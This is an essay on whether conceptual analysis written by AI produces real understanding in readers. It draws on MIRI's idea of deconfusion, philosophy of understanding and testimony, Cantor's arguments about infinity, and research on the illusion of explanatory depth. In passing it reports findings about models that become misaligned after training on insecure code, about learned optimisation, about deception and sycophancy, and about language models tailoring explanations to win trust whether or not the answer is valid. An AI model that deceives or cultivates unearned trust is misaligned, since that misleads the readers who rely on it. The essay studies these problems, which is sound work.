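# Does the conceptual clarity an AI produces transfer to the people who read it?

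## What is deconfusion, and why ask whether it transfers?

Deconfusion is research that makes it possible to think about a topic without talking nonsense. The word comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. *Deconfusion*, a reference page on LessWrong, gives the word two senses. The first is a particular branch of alignment research, a field whose researchers publish and argue on the LessWrong forum. The second is the same activity in any domain, such as a philosopher sorting out what people mean by "free will".

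Until recently, the people who did this work were also the first to benefit from it, because they puzzled over a concept and became less confused before writing about it for others. AI systems can now do the writing, and what they write often looks clear, but we can't tell from the text alone whether it helps readers think better.

### Why alignment researchers think they are confused

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) defines AI alignment as the technical problem of building highly capable AI systems that produce "all and only the outcomes their creators want". Much of the field's vocabulary, such as "goals", "agent" and "optimises", comes from everyday talk about people. Some researchers doubt that these words are precise enough to build on. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, an essay he put together with other MIRI staff, Nate Soares (2018)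 admits that he would need to take care to avoid nonsense when explaining what he meant by "optimization" or "aiming".

Soares's example starts from Deep Blue and AlphaGo, programs that play chess and Go. Nobody needs to fear that AlphaGo will take over the world, however much computing power it gets, and part of the reason seems to be that it reasons only about a Go board. So some of the difficulties of alignment seem to begin when a system reasons about the real world. But it is hard to say what reasoning about the real world means. It doesn't require the right physics, because ancient humans did it without suspecting that equations describe the universe. Perhaps it means building small representations of the whole of reality, but then it is unclear why a hunter-gatherer's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as one and a chessboard does not. Soares offers no answer and suspects that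 the questions are themselves confused. He concludes that he cannot yet name this part of the alignment problem precisely, let alone solve it.

Abram Demski, a MIRI colleague whom Rice and Manheim quote, went further. He doubted that there is any true notion of rationality or intelligence in the world to find, and he worked on the subject because he was still confused after granting that. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of agents, are still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones, as one of them writes in *Agent foundations: Not Really Math, Not Really Science*. In *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, Conitzer lists questions from a December 2025 alignment workshop, including whether agency is a good way of thinking about AI systems at all.

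Researchers disagree about how much this matters. MIRI's side compares alignment without better concepts to building a Moon rocket before anyone has invented calculus. Rice and Manheim collect the replies. Richard Ngo points out that work on the safety of machine learning also makes people less confused, so abstract theories of agency are not the only way to do it. Rohin Shah makes the more damaging objection that an imprecise theory of rationality is too many steps of inference away from a real AI system to help. If he is right, a person could come to think more clearly about agency without having anything useful to tell an engineer.

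### From Faraday's notebooks to Maxwell's equations

Soares uses "deconfusion" to mean, roughly, making it possible to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He claims that "deconfusion can be transferred between people", and MIRI's whole plan depended on this. A student today can reason about infinity more coherently than the best mathematicians of 1700 without being more talented. Soares thinks something similar has happened with AI risk. In 1998 serious people were saying things like "we could just unplug it", but twenty years later a fourteen-year-old could skip that stage by reading Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

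Two older cases support the claim. Michael Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena by following an intuition that he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work, invented a formal language for it and, in Soares's telling, reduced it to three lines. Archimedes could do useful work in both integral and differential calculus thousands of years before calculus existed in a form that people could pass on. Soares argues that both fields began to build properly on earlier work only once researchers had formalised the intuitions and could communicate them accurately.

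These stories of eventual success were picked with hindsight, and they don't show how much of the work fell to the reader. Maxwell, for example, had to invent a language before he could state what was in Faraday's notebooks. MIRI's own experience suggests that even a formal statement doesn't guarantee that readers will get the point. Logical induction, one of its main theoretical results, is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Soares calls the paper "an artifact witnessing that deconfusion", and says that writing it made its authors even less confused. But he kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood why anyone had done the research. He partly blamed himself, because his papers did a bad job of saying what he had been confused about in the first place. He also notes that the insight usually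 sounds obvious once someone has stated it. A reader who never felt the original confusion can therefore agree with the insight without seeing that it resolves anything.

MIRI counted this among its reasons to stop publishing most of its results by default and to wait until the ideas had distilled. The remark about authors may matter more for texts that an AI writes. The people who wrote the logical induction paper learned from writing it. When an AI does the writing, no human author gets that benefit, so people can gain only by reading.

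### Shimi's broader account

Adam Shimi noticed that colleagues used "deconfusion" to mean either foundational theory like MIRI's or distillation, which means explaining existing results better. In 2021 he proposed a different account, in which deconfusion dissolves a confusion by breaking an idea down into parts that people already understand better. The researcher always has some application in mind, even if it is only curiosity. The application guides which version of the idea they look for, so a researcher studying "agency" looks for the version that helps with the job at hand instead of the essence of agency.

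Deconfusion produces several kinds of conceptual tools. A "handle" is a definition or formula that makes an idea precise enough for people to use and criticise. When the basic terms for such a definition are missing, the researcher has to build a "language" first. A "translation" avoids that work by linking the confusing topic to a field whose ideas are clearer. Deconfusion also applies outside pure theory, and Shimi thinks that researchers who work on present-day models need it too. His most everyday example is a chef who explained to a cooking class what different techniques do to food. Shimi was still using the explanation years later.

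Someone who owns a good textbook but hasn't studied it yet is confused, but Shimi does not count studying it as deconfusion. On his account, an AI could therefore complete a piece of deconfusion while every human stayed as confused as before. Soares's account rules this out because it is about what a person can think. Shimi leaves out transfer, the passage of understanding from a text or its author to a reader.

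Even so, Shimi did not think a clear written account was enough. He had planned to present his essay as a deconfusion of "deconfusion" itself, but dropped that title after a conversation with Soares. He agreed that the account was useful but had not yet made anyone better at deconfusion.

### Conceptual and empirical research

Empirical research produces claims that experiments and measurements can test. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) cites as an example the finding by Betley and colleagues that language models become notably misaligned after further training on insecure code. Another team can test this finding by repeating the training and checking how the models behave.

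Conceptual research is work that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, with no experiment or formal check to settle the matter. Carlsmith's examples include the 2019 analysis of "learned optimization" by Hubinger and colleagues, which concerns, roughly, the danger that training a system towards one target produces a system that pursues a different one. What counts is how people can evaluate the work at the time they need to, whatever skills went into producing it. Relativity was a giant conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith does not class it as conceptual research, because physicists could check its predictions and its mathematics. (He thinks the lack of such checks makes conceptual work the more worrying kind to automate.)

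In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) divides alignment work by purpose. Conceptual research improves people's understanding of what alignment is aiming for and how to measure it, so designing a benchmark counts as conceptual and running the experiments as empirical. His division shows that confusion over concepts affects experiments too, because a score for deception is useful only if the concept of deception behind it is sound.

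### Text, feeling and ability

Suppose an AI writes six pages on what it takes for a system to reason about the real world, and draws a distinction that puts a hunter-gatherer on one side and a chess program on the other. The text is clear, in that it defines its terms and does not contradict itself. A researcher reads it, agrees, and feels that the question is settled. A week later, a colleague asks which side a delivery-planning program falls on. The program represents only addresses and lorries, but real lorries go where it sends them. If the researcher can answer and explain why, or can see that the distinction breaks down here, then the six pages have produced usable understanding, meaning the ability to explain an idea unaided, apply it to new cases and find the errors in it. If the researcher can only repeat the text, then it has produced only a feeling of understanding.

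The history above gives reasons to be cautious about taking a clear text as a sign that the feeling is sound, or the feeling as a sign of the ability. Faraday's notebooks were sprawling, yet Maxwell got more out of them than most readers get from a good textbook. MIRI's papers contained exact definitions and theorems, but some readers still misunderstood what the work was about. Someone who has just read a smooth summary of agency may report no confusion, while Soares and Demski, who had spent years on the subject and could show where the concept fails, both described themselves as confused.

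Many research products work whether or not anyone understands them, so the gap between feeling and ability does little harm. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour on a single processor, and tried to improve its scores on safety benchmarks. The strongest methods also worked on a benchmark the researchers had held back and on models up to 4.7 times larger. A developer could use one of these methods to make a model less deceptive without knowing why it works.

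Deconfusion has no equivalent of that developer. Its product is a change in what somebody can think, so if nobody's thinking changes, it has produced only a document. An AI might use the new concept in its own further work, but the people relying on that work would be as confused as before. Failure is also harder to notice. A program that doesn't work tends to crash or score badly, but a reader who has misunderstood an analysis gets no such signal and goes on choosing experiments and advising colleagues, perhaps with more confidence than before.

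### What AI systems can now do

AI systems have already reached or passed expert level in some kinds of research. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026) reports that by August 2026 an internal OpenAI model had resolved ten open problems and written each proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it. Clark's *Import AI 478* (October 2026) describes how agents at the safety startup Resolution formalised mathematics that the company wants for the theory of how neural networks generalise. The agents wrote about 600,000 lines of Lean in about a week, at an estimated cost of $135,000, after a human researcher had worked out two plans with them, one that people could follow and a 112-page version in atomic steps. In Chen and colleagues' study of alignment failures, the AI agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours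 each.

AI is less advanced at conceptual work, but it is improving. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) tests how well models judge arguments about philosophy and AI risk, whether their stated beliefs are consistent, and how they handle puzzles in decision theory. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, and the researchers put the practical ceiling at about 91. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

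Alignment researchers may soon have far more conceptual analysis to read than people could ever have written, and some of it will be wrong in ways that are hard to see. *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026) reports that in economic theory, models offer proofs of false theorems as readily as proofs of true ones, and that trust has replaced production as the bottleneck. *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a forum post from March 2026, nonetheless predicts that current systems could explain their theoretical advances well enough to give skilled humans the key insights. Cooper and colleagues write of a core hope that AIs will "help us understand our situation", but their index scores the models and doesn't measure what a person can do after reading a model's argument.

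## What must a reader be able to do to count as understanding?

Usable understanding is an ability, so testing whether a reader has it requires first saying which tasks the reader should be able to do. Philosophers have worked on this mostly to separate understanding from knowledge. Duncan Pritchard describes a father who tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now knows why it burned down, because his father is right and the boy has good reason to believe him. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so it would be odd to say that he understands why the house burned down.

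Alison Hills, in *Understanding Why* (2016), lists what someone in the boy's position is missing. She writes *p* for the fact and *q* for the reason behind it. A person who understands why *p* must believe, correctly, that *q* is why *p*, and must also be able, in the right circumstances, to do these things:

- follow somebody else's explanation of why *p*;
- explain why *p* in their own words;
- conclude from *q* that *p* is true, or probably true;
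- conclude from a similar reason, *q′*, that a similar fact, *p′*, is true or probably true;
- given *p*, find the right explanation, *q*;
- given *p′*, find the right explanation, *q′*.

The boy can do one of these tasks from memory alone. If someone asks why the house burned down, he correctly answers "faulty wiring". But if he saw a frayed cable under an office carpet, he wouldn't realize that the office might burn down too. The tasks with *p′* and *q′* are the hardest to fake, because a reader can't do them just by remembering the text.

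Hills does not list the ability to find an error in the explanation among the abilities that understanding requires. She can leave it out because she assumes the explanation is correct, but readers of an AI's analysis can't safely assume that.

Some philosophers object that these abilities are only what it takes to know a correct explanation, so understanding is just knowledge. The dispute makes little difference to anyone testing readers, because nearly everyone in it agrees that a person can memorise an accurate explanation without understanding it, and that such a person lacks some ability to reason with it.

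### What proofs are for

A proof can settle whether a mathematical statement is true and still leave mathematicians dissatisfied. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof relied on an enormous computer calculation, and many mathematicians disliked it. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston argued that this dislike had little to do with doubts about the theorem and reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". He compared it to the experience of people new to computers, who print out the first 10,000 prime numbers and then find that they didn't really want the list. For Thurston, mathematicians succeed when their work enables people to think more clearly about mathematics, which is close to what Soares means by deconfusion. An essay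 on AI and mathematics in the Boston Review quotes a similar complaint from Frank Bonsall, who saw no way to reach "our own personal understanding" of an argument partly hidden in a box.

In *Mathematical Understanding*, Jeremy Avigad (2026) tries to define the understanding that Thurston and Bonsall were asking for. He describes it as the set of abilities that enable somebody to reason successfully towards a mathematical goal. One of his reasons is that mathematicians keep publishing new proofs of old theorems, which would be pointless if proofs served only to establish truth.

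His example is an ancient observation about square numbers. The number 5 is 2² + 1², and 13 is 3² + 2². Their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, 7² + 4². This always happens, and school algebra is enough to prove it:

(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can check this by multiplying out both sides, but that doesn't explain where the right-hand side came from. Another proof uses numbers of the form a + bi, where i is a square root of −1. The "norm" of such a number is defined as a² + b². A short calculation shows that the norm of a product is the product of the norms. Since a norm is a sum of two squares, the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares.

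Now suppose somebody asks whether numbers of the form a² + 2b² behave in the same way, so that the product of two of them also has that form. (For instance, 3 is 1² + 2 × 1², and 3 × 3 = 9 is 1² + 2 × 2².) A reader who saw how the proof used the norm can replace i with a square root of −2 and reuse the argument. One who only checked the algebra has to start again, even though they too had a correct proof and could justify every line of it.

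Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré, who wrote in 1908 that most people who study a proof want to know both whether its steps are correct and "why they are linked together in one order rather than in another". Avigad concludes that understanding a proof partly means seeing how someone could have discovered it.

He treats concepts in the same way. A group, in mathematics, is roughly a collection with one well-behaved operation, such as the rotations of a square. When a teacher says that a student understands the concept of a group, Avigad thinks the teacher means that the student has several abilities, such as stating the definition, coming up with examples and recognising them, telling different kinds of groups apart and applying theorems about them. A pupil can master the concept of a number, in the sense of "how many", without ever seeing the formal definition. The abilities expected of a student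 also differ from those expected of an expert, so "understands groups" is a vague phrase, which Avigad accepts as long as people can spell out the abilities when it matters. By this standard, someone who offers an analysis of "agency" ought to be able to say what its readers will be able to do afterwards.

Not everyone explains understanding in terms of abilities. The Boston Review essay points out that no two philosophers now working on mathematical understanding define it the same way, and it quotes the mathematician Marie-France Vignéras, for whom understanding comes suddenly, when one direction becomes "more dense, or more luminous". Avigad acknowledges that the proof with norms gives even seasoned experts a warm feeling. But he takes the feeling as a sign that there is something to explain, and he looks for the explanation in what people can do.

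### Passwords and regeneration

People without these abilities can still sound as if they have them, even to themselves. In *Guessing the Teacher's Password* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky recalls being proud at age nine of knowing that light, sound and matter were waves. When he was older, he came across the wave equation in a physics textbook. He could follow the derivation, but he had to think about the equation on and off for three days before it seemed obvious. He realised only then that he had never had any idea what physicists meant by "wave".

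He also imagines a classroom with a metal plate next to a radiator. The far side of the plate feels warmer than the near side, and the teacher asks why. A pupil who remembers some phrases from earlier lessons says, "Maybe because of heat conduction?" Yudkowsky calls this guessing the password. The pupil is offering words that the teacher might reward, but they don't lead the pupil to expect one thing rather than another. Conduction would suggest that the near side should be warmer, so a pupil who understood it would be more puzzled by the plate and might start measuring temperatures to find out what was going on.

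Readers of the essay objected that everybody has to start with words. A child who hears that light and sound are both waves at least learns that they have something in common, and can build on that later. This seems right, and Yudkowsky partly agrees. He accepts that the phrase "heat conduction" can be a first step as long as the pupil doesn't mistake it for the answer.

Three months later, in *Truly Part Of You*, Yudkowsky proposed that people test themselves by asking whether they could regenerate a piece of knowledge if it vanished from their minds. Someone who has only heard that light is waves would have to go back and ask a physicist. The test gets stricter as a person imagines losing more. Yudkowsky thinks he could prove Pythagoras's theorem again if he lost every proof of it, but he is less sure he would notice that there was something to prove if he lost the theorem as well. To show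 why this matters, he describes a shepherd who drops a pebble into a bucket whenever a sheep leaves the fold and takes one out whenever a sheep returns. An apprentice who thinks the bucket works by magic won't know what to do after dropping in an extra pebble by accident.

The test resembles Avigad's idea that understanding a proof includes seeing how someone could have found it, but it is easy to make too strict. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, one reader describes teaching himself mathematics from algebra to calculus. Whenever he understood a proof he could solve the problems, but he felt he could never have come up with the proof himself. By Hills's list, he understands a great deal. Another commenter points out that nobody can work out the foreign word for "desk" from anything else they know. If readers had to regenerate a concept from nothing, they would be repeating the original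 discovery, and people write discoveries down so that others don't have to do that. It is fairer to ask that readers be able to rebuild the idea from the simpler ideas it rests on after they have forgotten the wording.

### Eight plus infinity

MIRI's own example of a confusion that went away is a good one for trying out these tests, because mathematicians know the right answers. Soares remembers wondering, at the age of ten, how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if he subtracted infinity from both sides. Written out, the puzzle looks like this:

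8 + ∞ = ∞

8 + ∞ − ∞ = ∞ − ∞

8 = 0

Something has gone wrong, but it's hard for a ten-year-old to say where. Soares says that by age twenty he was no longer confused, because he had met the concepts that later mathematicians worked out. The most important came from Georg Cantor, who founded set theory in the nineteenth century.

Cantor found a way to define "the same size" without counting. Two collections have the same size if their members can be paired so that each has exactly one partner in the other collection. A waiter can check that there are as many forks as knives by laying them out in pairs and looking for a spare. For finite collections, pairing and counting always agree. Pairing also works for infinite collections, which nobody can finish counting, because a single rule can pair off all their members.

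"8 + ∞ = ∞" means that adding eight apples to the whole numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on makes the collection no larger. We can pair the apples with the numbers 0 to 7, then the old 0 with 8, the old 1 with 9 and, in general, the old *n* with *n* + 8. Each item in the enlarged collection then has exactly one partner among the whole numbers, and vice versa, so the two collections are the same size.

So the first line of the puzzle is correct, and the trouble starts with the subtraction. To subtract is to take things away and see how many remain. If you have seven apples and take away three, it doesn't matter which three you choose, because four always remain. With infinite collections the choice does matter. Take all the whole numbers away from the whole numbers, and nothing remains. Take away only 8, 9, 10 and so on, and the eight numbers from 0 to 7 remain. Both times you took away a collection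 of the same infinite size, as the pairing of *n* with *n* + 8 shows. By starting at a different number you can make the remainder as large as you like. "∞ − ∞" therefore has no definite value, and the second line of the puzzle doesn't mean anything. (Subtracting 8 from infinity is harmless, since infinitely many whole numbers remain whichever eight you remove.)

Suppose Ana and Ben have both read this explanation. Both can recite the definition of "the same size" and will tell you that you can't subtract infinity from infinity. A friend asks them about collections the explanation didn't cover.

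**Even numbers.** Ana and Ben both say, correctly, that there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. Ben's reason is that both collections are infinite. Ana pairs each whole number *n* with 2*n*, so that 1 goes with 2, 2 with 4 and 3 with 6. The friend objects that if you pair each even number with itself, all the odd numbers are left over. Ana agrees, but says two collections are the same size if at least one pairing leaves nothing over. Ben repeats that both collections are infinite.

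Can the positive fractions also be paired with 0, 1, 2 and so on? This looks harder, because there are infinitely many fractions between 0 and 1 alone. Ben says yes for the same reason as before, and he is right again. Ana first tries to list the fractions in order of size, but gets stuck because there is no smallest one. Then she sorts them by the sum of top and bottom. The sum 2 gives only 1/1. The sum 3 gives 1/2 and 2/1, and the sum 4 gives 1/3 and 3/1, leaving out 2/2 because it equals 1/1. Each group is finite and every fraction turns up eventually (5/8 is in the group for 13), so she can pair the first fraction on her list with 0, the next with 1, and so on.

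The real numbers include every decimal, even those like π that go on for ever without repeating. Ben says yes for the third time, and now he is wrong. Ana can't find a pairing, but she realises this doesn't prove that none exists, because a cleverer person might find one. To justify a "no", she would need an argument that rules out every possible pairing at once.

It took Cantor to find that argument, so it would be unfair to expect it of Ana. The friend explains it to both of them. Suppose someone claims to have a complete list of the decimals between 0 and 1, which begins:

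0.141…

0.552…

0.335…

We can build a new decimal from the first digit of the first number on the list, the second digit of the second number, and so on, writing 4 where that digit is a 5 and 5 where it isn't. Here the new decimal begins 0.544. It differs from the first number in the first place, from the second number in the second place, and so on, so the list is incomplete. The same method works on any list, so no pairing with the whole numbers can include all the real numbers. There are therefore more real numbers than whole numbers.

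Ben can soon recite this argument too. The friend then asks why they can't just put the missing number at the top of the list. Ana answers that this would make a new list, and the recipe would produce a number missing from that one as well. Next, the friend asks why the same recipe doesn't show that there are too many fractions to list. Ben decides that it does, and that Ana's list of fractions must have been wrong. Ana sees that the recipe would produce a decimal that isn't on her list, but there is no reason to think this decimal is a fraction, so the recipe doesn't show that her list is missing one.

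Ana can follow the friend's argument, explain things in her own words and deal with similar cases, as Hills requires. She also catches a mistake, which Hills doesn't require. She did not need Cantor's talent to do this. Ben still has much of the child's confusion, because he thinks of infinity as one enormous number and has only learned not to subtract it. He may well feel as sure as Ana does, since people commonly overrate their understanding. If the friend had asked only for a yes or no about the even numbers and the fractions, Ben would have done as well as Ana.

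### Can a speaker pass on understanding?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* explains that philosophers use "testimony" for any case in which one person tells another something. Most philosophers agree that people can get knowledge this way. Allan Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, asks whether people can pass on understanding in the same sense, and calls those who think so optimists and those who don't pessimists.

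Linda Zagzebski thinks the most a teacher can do is recreate the conditions in which understanding tends to arise, and hope that it arises in the student. Hills's list of abilities leads to a similar view, since a person can accept on trust that *q* is why *p* without gaining any of them. Pritchard's reason is that understanding why something happened is a cognitive achievement, while knowing why need not be, as Lawler (2018) explains in *Understanding why, knowing why, and cognitive achievements*. If the achievement has to be the hearer's own, a speaker can't provide it for them.

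Kenneth Boyd's *Testifying Understanding* (2015) answers this question with an example from baseball. With a runner on third base and two outs, the pitcher deliberately throws four bad pitches, which lets the batter walk to first base. A fan explains to a baffled newcomer that this batter is excellent and might well bring the runner home, while the next one is poor, and the pitcher needs only one more out to end the inning.

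The newcomer seems to understand after hearing this, and it is easy to check by asking whether the pitcher would do the same if the next batter were even better (probably not) or if there were already a runner on every base (no, because the free walk would push a runner home and give away a run). But to answer such questions, the newcomer must already know what an out is and how teams score. Boyd accordingly claims only that testimony can pass on understanding that is easy, either because the matter is simple or because the hearer is an expert who finds it easy. Malfatti and Findl, in *Epistemic Authority and the Transmission of Understanding*, also defend the optimists' side, but they say that the conditions for passing on understanding are very different from those for passing on knowledge.

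The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they often have different kinds of telling in mind. If the fan had said only that the walk was good tactics, the newcomer might have known that it was, but not understood why. Likewise, Ana would have to take it on trust if a friend told her only that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, but she can check the argument with the list for herself. A pessimist can reply that once Ana checks the argument, she is no longer relying on testimony. That may be so, but it's mainly a point about what "testimony" means. Someone writing an explanation cares about how much work it leaves to the reader, and here Ana's case supports the optimists, because she learned in a conversation what no mathematician in 1700 knew. Ben got much less from the same explanation, so the pessimists are right that the hearer has to do part of the work.

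Boyd's condition is the difficult part of deconfusion. An expert may find a complex explanation easy because the ideas it rests on are already clear to them. But specialists are still confused about the basic ideas in agency or optimisation, so perhaps no reader will find an explanation easy.

Whether the speaker is an AI matters a great deal for knowledge, because someone who accepts a claim on trust depends on the speaker being reliable. It matters less for understanding, because the test of whether a reader understands is what she can now do, whoever gave her the explanation. Some optimists argue that speakers can give others an understanding they lack themselves, provided they have a good grasp of the theory or diagram they use in the explanation. If so, people can learn from an AI without first settling whether it understands anything.

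But the reader may still have to trust the AI about the premises. The newcomer at the baseball game can't check that one batter is excellent and the next one poor. If the fan had made this up, the newcomer would have learned a neat but wrong explanation of the pitcher's decision, and could still have applied it easily to other games. Hills would not call this understanding, because *q* has to be the real reason, but the newcomer would not notice the difference. AI systems do pose this risk, as Koren found with proofs in economics. Ana can check all of Cantor's argument, so she doesn't need to know who wrote it. An argument about whether agency is a useful way to think about AI systems, however, is likely to depend on claims about how real systems behave and judgements about which examples matter, and few readers can check all of these.

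A good teacher also does more than present reasons. In *ChatGPT, Education, and Understanding*, Malfatti (2025) identifies the skills and virtues teachers need when their aim is understanding, and asks how far ChatGPT has them or could acquire them with suitable changes. Ana and Ben's friend used one such skill when asking for reasons and raising objections. A book can't do this for a particular reader, but a chatbot can, if it keeps asking after the reader has given a correct answer. Ben was right about the even numbers and the fractions, and a teacher who had stopped there would have thought he understood.

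## Why can a clear text leave only the feeling of understanding?

Ben read a correct, clear explanation and still came away surer of himself than he should have been. People also overestimate how well they understand everyday objects such as zips. Most later work on the subject builds on an experiment that the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes its steps. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, including a zip and a can opener. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation in which each step had to lead to the next. They answered a question that required a grasp of the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

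Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their understanding of a mechanism lower after having to explain it. They called this initial overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as national capitals, of film plots, or of procedures such as cooking pasta.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) summarises the likely reasons people feel they understand something when they don't. People remember what a bicycle looks like and overestimate how much they could recall about its parts. If they can name the parts, they mistake that for knowing what the parts do. They also can't easily tell when an explanation is complete, as they can when the answer is a single fact, such as the capital of France. And most people get little practice at explaining things, because they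 take in far more explanations than they give.

A reader of an essay on agency probably has a harder time checking their understanding than someone thinking about how a zip works. They learn new terms, such as "world model", but nobody has a finished explanation of agency that they could compare with their own. They also can't take agency apart to see how it works, as they could with a zip.

### What the fall in ratings measures

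A fall in ratings shows that people changed how they described their own understanding, not how much they actually understood, and they could have had several reasons for the change. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* raises the possibility that they misread the opening question. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to pair a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of radio waves. Participants may likewise start by rating how well they can use a zip, then rate how well they know its mechanism once they have had to describe it, in which case both ratings may have been accurate.

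People also tend to give lower ratings the second time they are asked, whatever happened in between. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) addressed both worries in two of their three experiments by telling participants at the outset that "understanding" meant being able to describe every step from start to finish, and by adding a comparison group that explained nothing. Even with these changes, explaining lowered participants' ratings.

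But explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood things they had not explained. In one of the experiments, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices, explained one, and then rated all six again. Their ratings of the other five fell as well. Across the three experiments, the effect extended to unrelated topics, and people who had struggled to explain a zip said they knew less about how snow forms. If explaining a zip only showed people the gaps in what they knew about zips, their confidence about snow should not have fallen. At least part of the fall must be a general loss of confidence.

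*A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis also from Waterloo, reports six experiments that make the illusion look even more fragile. Participants showed no illusion about common procedures, which agrees with Rozenblit and Keil. But when participants rated these procedures alongside the usual items, the illusion disappeared altogether. Perhaps people rate items against one another, so someone who has just given "cooking pasta" a seven gives zips a lower first rating. If changing the list can remove the illusion, the size of the fall in ratings can't be a reliable measure of how much people overrate their understanding.

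The thesis also gives the best reason to think that part of the drop in ratings reflects real gaps in understanding. It compared how well people thought they understood an item with how well they explained it, as judged by ChatGPT. The more people had overrated their understanding of an item, the more their rating fell afterwards, but only for items they had explained. So failing to explain a zip seems both to show people what they don't know about zips and to make them feel, for a while, less knowledgeable about most other things. Only the first effect depends on what they understood, so anyone who wants to know how much Ben understands should judge his explanation rather than how discouraged he is afterwards.

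### Ease and insight

One likely reason readers overestimate how well they understand a text is processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in. *The seductions of clarity* (2021), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, summarises research showing that people are more likely to believe a statement in a legible typeface and more likely to accept an idea merely because it is familiar. Both habits have a sensible basis, since subjects usually feel easy to people who have a lot of experience with them, and experience tends to bring accuracy. Rolf Reber and Christian Unkelbach used Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, to show that treating ease as a sign of truth works well for someone who meets more true statements than false ones.

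Readers can overestimate their understanding when they take a text's ease as evidence of it, even if the text is correct and believing it too readily does no harm. A page may feel easy because the reader knows the subject or because the writer has removed everything that could have confused them, and the feeling is much the same in both cases.

Some invented figures show why this matters. Suppose that half the people who read an essay come to understand it. In a rough draft, eight in ten of those who understand it find it easy to read, against two in ten of those who don't. A reader who finds the draft easy then has this chance of being among those who understand:

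(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 80%

Now an editor polishes the prose. Everyone who understands the essay finds it easy, but so do eight in ten of the others:

(1.0 × 0.5) / (1.0 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 56%

Readers feel at least as comfortable as before, but their comfort is now little better than a coin toss as a guide to whether they understand. In practice the polishing would probably help some of them understand, so this is no argument for bad writing. But readers who judge their understanding by how smoothly a text reads will judge it less accurately when the writer is a good stylist, and AI systems write smoothly on any subject.

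A sudden sense of insight can mislead people too. In *The Dark Side of Eureka*, Laukkonen and colleagues (2020) report that artificially induced "aha" moments make facts feel true. A year later, Laukkonen and others reported that aha experiences predict correct solutions. Both findings can hold, because the feeling can reflect the work someone did on a problem before suddenly seeing the answer, but there is no such work behind a feeling that was induced from outside. An essay that sets up a puzzle and then neatly resolves it may well give its readers the induced feeling.

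### Clarity as a reason to stop

Nguyen starts from the fact that nobody has time to investigate everything thoroughly. People need some sign that they have thought about a matter enough, and he proposes that they rely on a feeling of clarity, so they keep thinking while they are confused and stop once things seem clear. This sign can only be rough, because being certain that they understood something would take the exhaustive investigation they were trying to avoid. So people can feel clear about something they don't understand, and anyone who can produce this feeling in others can get them to stop thinking before they find the flaws.

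Nguyen asks what understanding feels like in order to see how someone might fake it. The feeling starts with the pleasure of pieces falling into place, followed by a sense of facility as new cases become easy to classify and explain. Conspiracy theories can produce both. A person who believes that a hidden elite controls the newspapers and the universities can explain any unwelcome article in seconds, and Nguyen quotes a believer in a flat Earth who finds that the universe is "now more manageable". Whoever invents such a theory can choose whatever is most satisfying, because they aren't constrained by the facts as an honest writer is. The theory can also have flaws beneath the surface, as long as nobody checks.

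Someone who believes in a hidden elite can easily apply that wrong idea to new cases, as can a newcomer whom a fan has misled about baseball. A test of understanding therefore has to include questions to which somebody knows the right answers. Such questions are simple enough to write about infinite collections but much harder to write about agency.

Nguyen's manipulators spread falsehoods, but the mechanism can also work with true statements and without any intent to deceive. He points out that an excellent pastry shop is a hostile environment for someone trying to eat healthily, though the baker means no harm. AI systems may similarly hinder someone trying to understand, without anyone intending it. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, warn that language models tailor their explanations to increase the questioner's trust, often regardless of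 whether the answer is valid. They add that people tend to stop looking for other explanations once they have been given one, especially if it matches what they already suspected. Ben did this with a correct explanation when he settled on "both collections are infinite".

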